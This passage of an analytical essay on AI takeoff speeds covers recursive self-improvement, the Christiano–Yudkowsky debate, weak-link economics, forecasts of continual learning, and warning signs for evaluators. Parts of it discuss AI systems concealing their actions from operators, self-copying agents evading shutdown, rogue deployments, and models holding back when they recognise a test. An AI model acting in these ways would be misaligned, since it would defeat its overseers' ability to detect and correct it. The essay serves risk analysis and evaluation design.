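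For example, suppose four steps remain and each would take 18 months at today's pace, or six years in total. If each completed step doubles the speed of research, the steps instead take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, or less than three years in total. Under the product model, most of the risk comes from the last and shortest step.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a 2023 forecasting model, describes the same pattern. Early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of the research, so a so-called slow takeoff can end quickly even if no single insight causes a jump.

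In December 2025, Patel wrote that he found it very hard to believe that automated researchers lacking learning abilities that children have would solve general intelligence, a problem humans had worked on for most of a century. He compared the idea to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale and makes it up in volume.

By November 2026, Patel expected automated research to compress an enormous amount of progress into a single year. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. So he now thinks AI can automate research before it learns like a person. Greenblatt predicted the same order in 2025, when he expected AI research to be fully automated before AI matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job.

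If they are right about the order, continual learning could start late but still develop quickly. Compressing the work helps most with steps that consist of programming and quick experiments. It helps less if, as Reed argues, the remaining steps need months of real experience, and it can't speed up an investigator's reaction when an agent needs to learn from it.

### The case for smooth progress

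In the same December essay, Patel argued that nobody would solve continual learning in one go. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers were still improving five years later. He expected some company to release a first version in 2026, rivals to learn how it worked by using it, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. A company that suddenly had a complete solution might win outright, he wrote, but earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chat users, had never kept one company ahead for long.

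The fact that rivals copy each advance within months is a good reason to doubt that one company will gain a large, lasting lead, but it is less reassuring about the total risk because copying also spreads the advance. If every large developer gained the last ability needed for a dangerous scenario in the same year, competition would have spread the increase in risk across more companies without slowing it.

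*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the most influential general case for smooth AI progress. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he defines slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean very fast growth, averaging about 19% a year over those four years.

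Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. He concludes that the world should already be changing rapidly by the time the most powerful systems arrive. He thinks this pattern has held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

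He thinks the best counterargument is that chimpanzees are quite similar to humans but have had far less impact. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific progress, whereas developers will try to make every version of AI as useful as they can. He also argues that AI would not suddenly improve itself, because a worse AI would do so more slowly first.

In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky disputes the inference from similar technology to similar impact. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the effect. As an example, he says that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, in the product model, a system with three of the four abilities has only a ninth of the final chance of success.

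Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will hold back because it expects them to catch it, whereas one that is sure of hiding everything can act. A small improvement in concealment could therefore produce a complete change in behaviour, with no smaller attempts beforehand to warn the operators.

He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times it grows until something stops it. The same arithmetic applies to agents that copy themselves. Suppose 100 copies are running and, after counting new copies and shutdowns, their number is multiplied by 0.9 each month on average. After two years, about eight remain. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead, there are about 985. A modest improvement in evading shutdown could raise the multiplier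 from below 1 to above 1.

The chain-reaction argument seems right for self-copying agents, though populations that die out would still give people some warning. The claim about incentives fits a patient system with a long-term plan better than anything observed so far. The agents in AISI's July incident acted even though they couldn't hide what they were doing, but they were pursuing a task someone had given them, so their carelessness is weak evidence of how a system with a plan to protect would behave.

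Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output is the right thing to watch. Regulation and slow adoption might keep growth ordinary until a catastrophe. None of the scenarios examined here requires the economy to double first, so Christiano's test could give no warning even if he is right about technology.

Christiano never regarded a gradual takeoff as certain, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-third chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's more recent view, which is that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Such a system could come after many slightly worse ones, as Christiano's essay predicts, and still leave people very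 little time to respond.

### Weak links in automation

Economists have studied a similar question about growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Work consists of many tasks, and the ones that haven't improved, which Jones calls weak links, limit the gains from those that have.

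Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let *s* be the share of GDP those tasks account for, and let σ measure how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Output is then multiplied by:

*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP, with σ at their preferred value of 0.3, would raise output by a little under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ, and at 0.75 the same automation would more than triple output.

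They also simulate the spread of automation to more tasks. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can reach infinite income, so the model breaks down there. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

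Weak links slow change, so they predict a long quiet period, but they are weaker evidence than often assumed that the period will end gradually. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear, much as the last arrival has the largest effect in the product model. In an extreme version, where a plan is only as good as its weakest ability, the chance of success stays at 0.1 through three arrivals and jumps to 0.9 with the fourth.

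Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone might misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A hospital needs hundreds of parts to work, so disabling one may be enough to shut it down. An AI could therefore be dangerous while still far too limited to transform the economy. However, a long plan to seize power also has weak links, and in that case the delay helps people.

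### Forecasts of when continual learning will arrive

Expert forecasts differ too much to settle whether the last steps will be fast. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to fix agents' weaknesses, including their lack of continual learning. Two months later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

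In the 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, seven people estimated the chance that agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. Six people estimated the chance that the first transformative AI would learn continually, with transformative AI defined as AI able to do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half its wages. Four put it above 50%, and three of those put it above 70%.

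With so few answers, one person changing their mind would move a result by about 15 percentage points, so the comments are more useful than the totals. One respondent gave 40% for widespread use within three years but about 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost, reliability or security. Progress could again happen without release, and a company might well use such a prototype for its own research first.

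*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar split over the speed of AI progress generally. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both think the situation is serious enough to need a plan, since even a 20% chance of something so abrupt is too high to ignore.

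### Signs that one last ability is missing

Overall success rates give poor warning of a sharp increase in risk. In the illustrative model, a system with three of the four abilities a plan requires still fails 93% of the time in a single attempt, and an evaluator might reasonably report that it can't carry out the plan. Where the failures happen is more informative. If attempts used to fail at every stage and now nearly all fail at the same one, the system probably has the other abilities. METR's findings from early 2026 already looked somewhat like this for rogue deployments, where the main obstacle came after launch.

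Evaluators could also supply the suspected missing ability. They might give an agent complete and accurate notes, load a company handbook into every session, provide skill files written by experts, or have a person tell it what the defenders will do next. Suppose a plan needs three abilities that each have a 0.9 chance of success, plus adaptation, which has a 0.1 chance. Raising adaptation to 0.9 increases the plan's chance of success from 0.07 to 0.66, while perfecting one of the other abilities increases it only to 0.08.

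The warning sign is a plan that works most of the time once evaluators supply one missing ability. A large improvement isn't enough by itself, because if two abilities are missing, supplying either one also multiplies the chance of success by nine, but only from 0.008 to 0.07. The test can miss the danger if the model recognises the test and holds back, or if the evaluators' help is worse than what the model would eventually do for itself.

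Some signs would appear outside such tests:

- **Faster pooling:** a lesson that one instance learns reaches all the others within hours, in many kinds of work and without people choosing what to share.
- **Cheaper separate weights:** companies can afford to keep a continually updated model for each customer.
- **Longer survival:** self-copying agents that escape control leave close to one working copy each, on average, before someone shuts them down.
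- **Learning methods built by AI:** agents design and test improvements to how agents learn, and the time between improvements shrinks.

People might see these signs and still not act. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but isn't clearly safer in every respect. One reason for doubt is that people get used to small steps. A company could watch a dangerous plan's success rate rise from 0.01% to 0.09%, then 0.8%, then 7% over several years without any disaster, and approve the next improvement because the previous three had seemed harmless.
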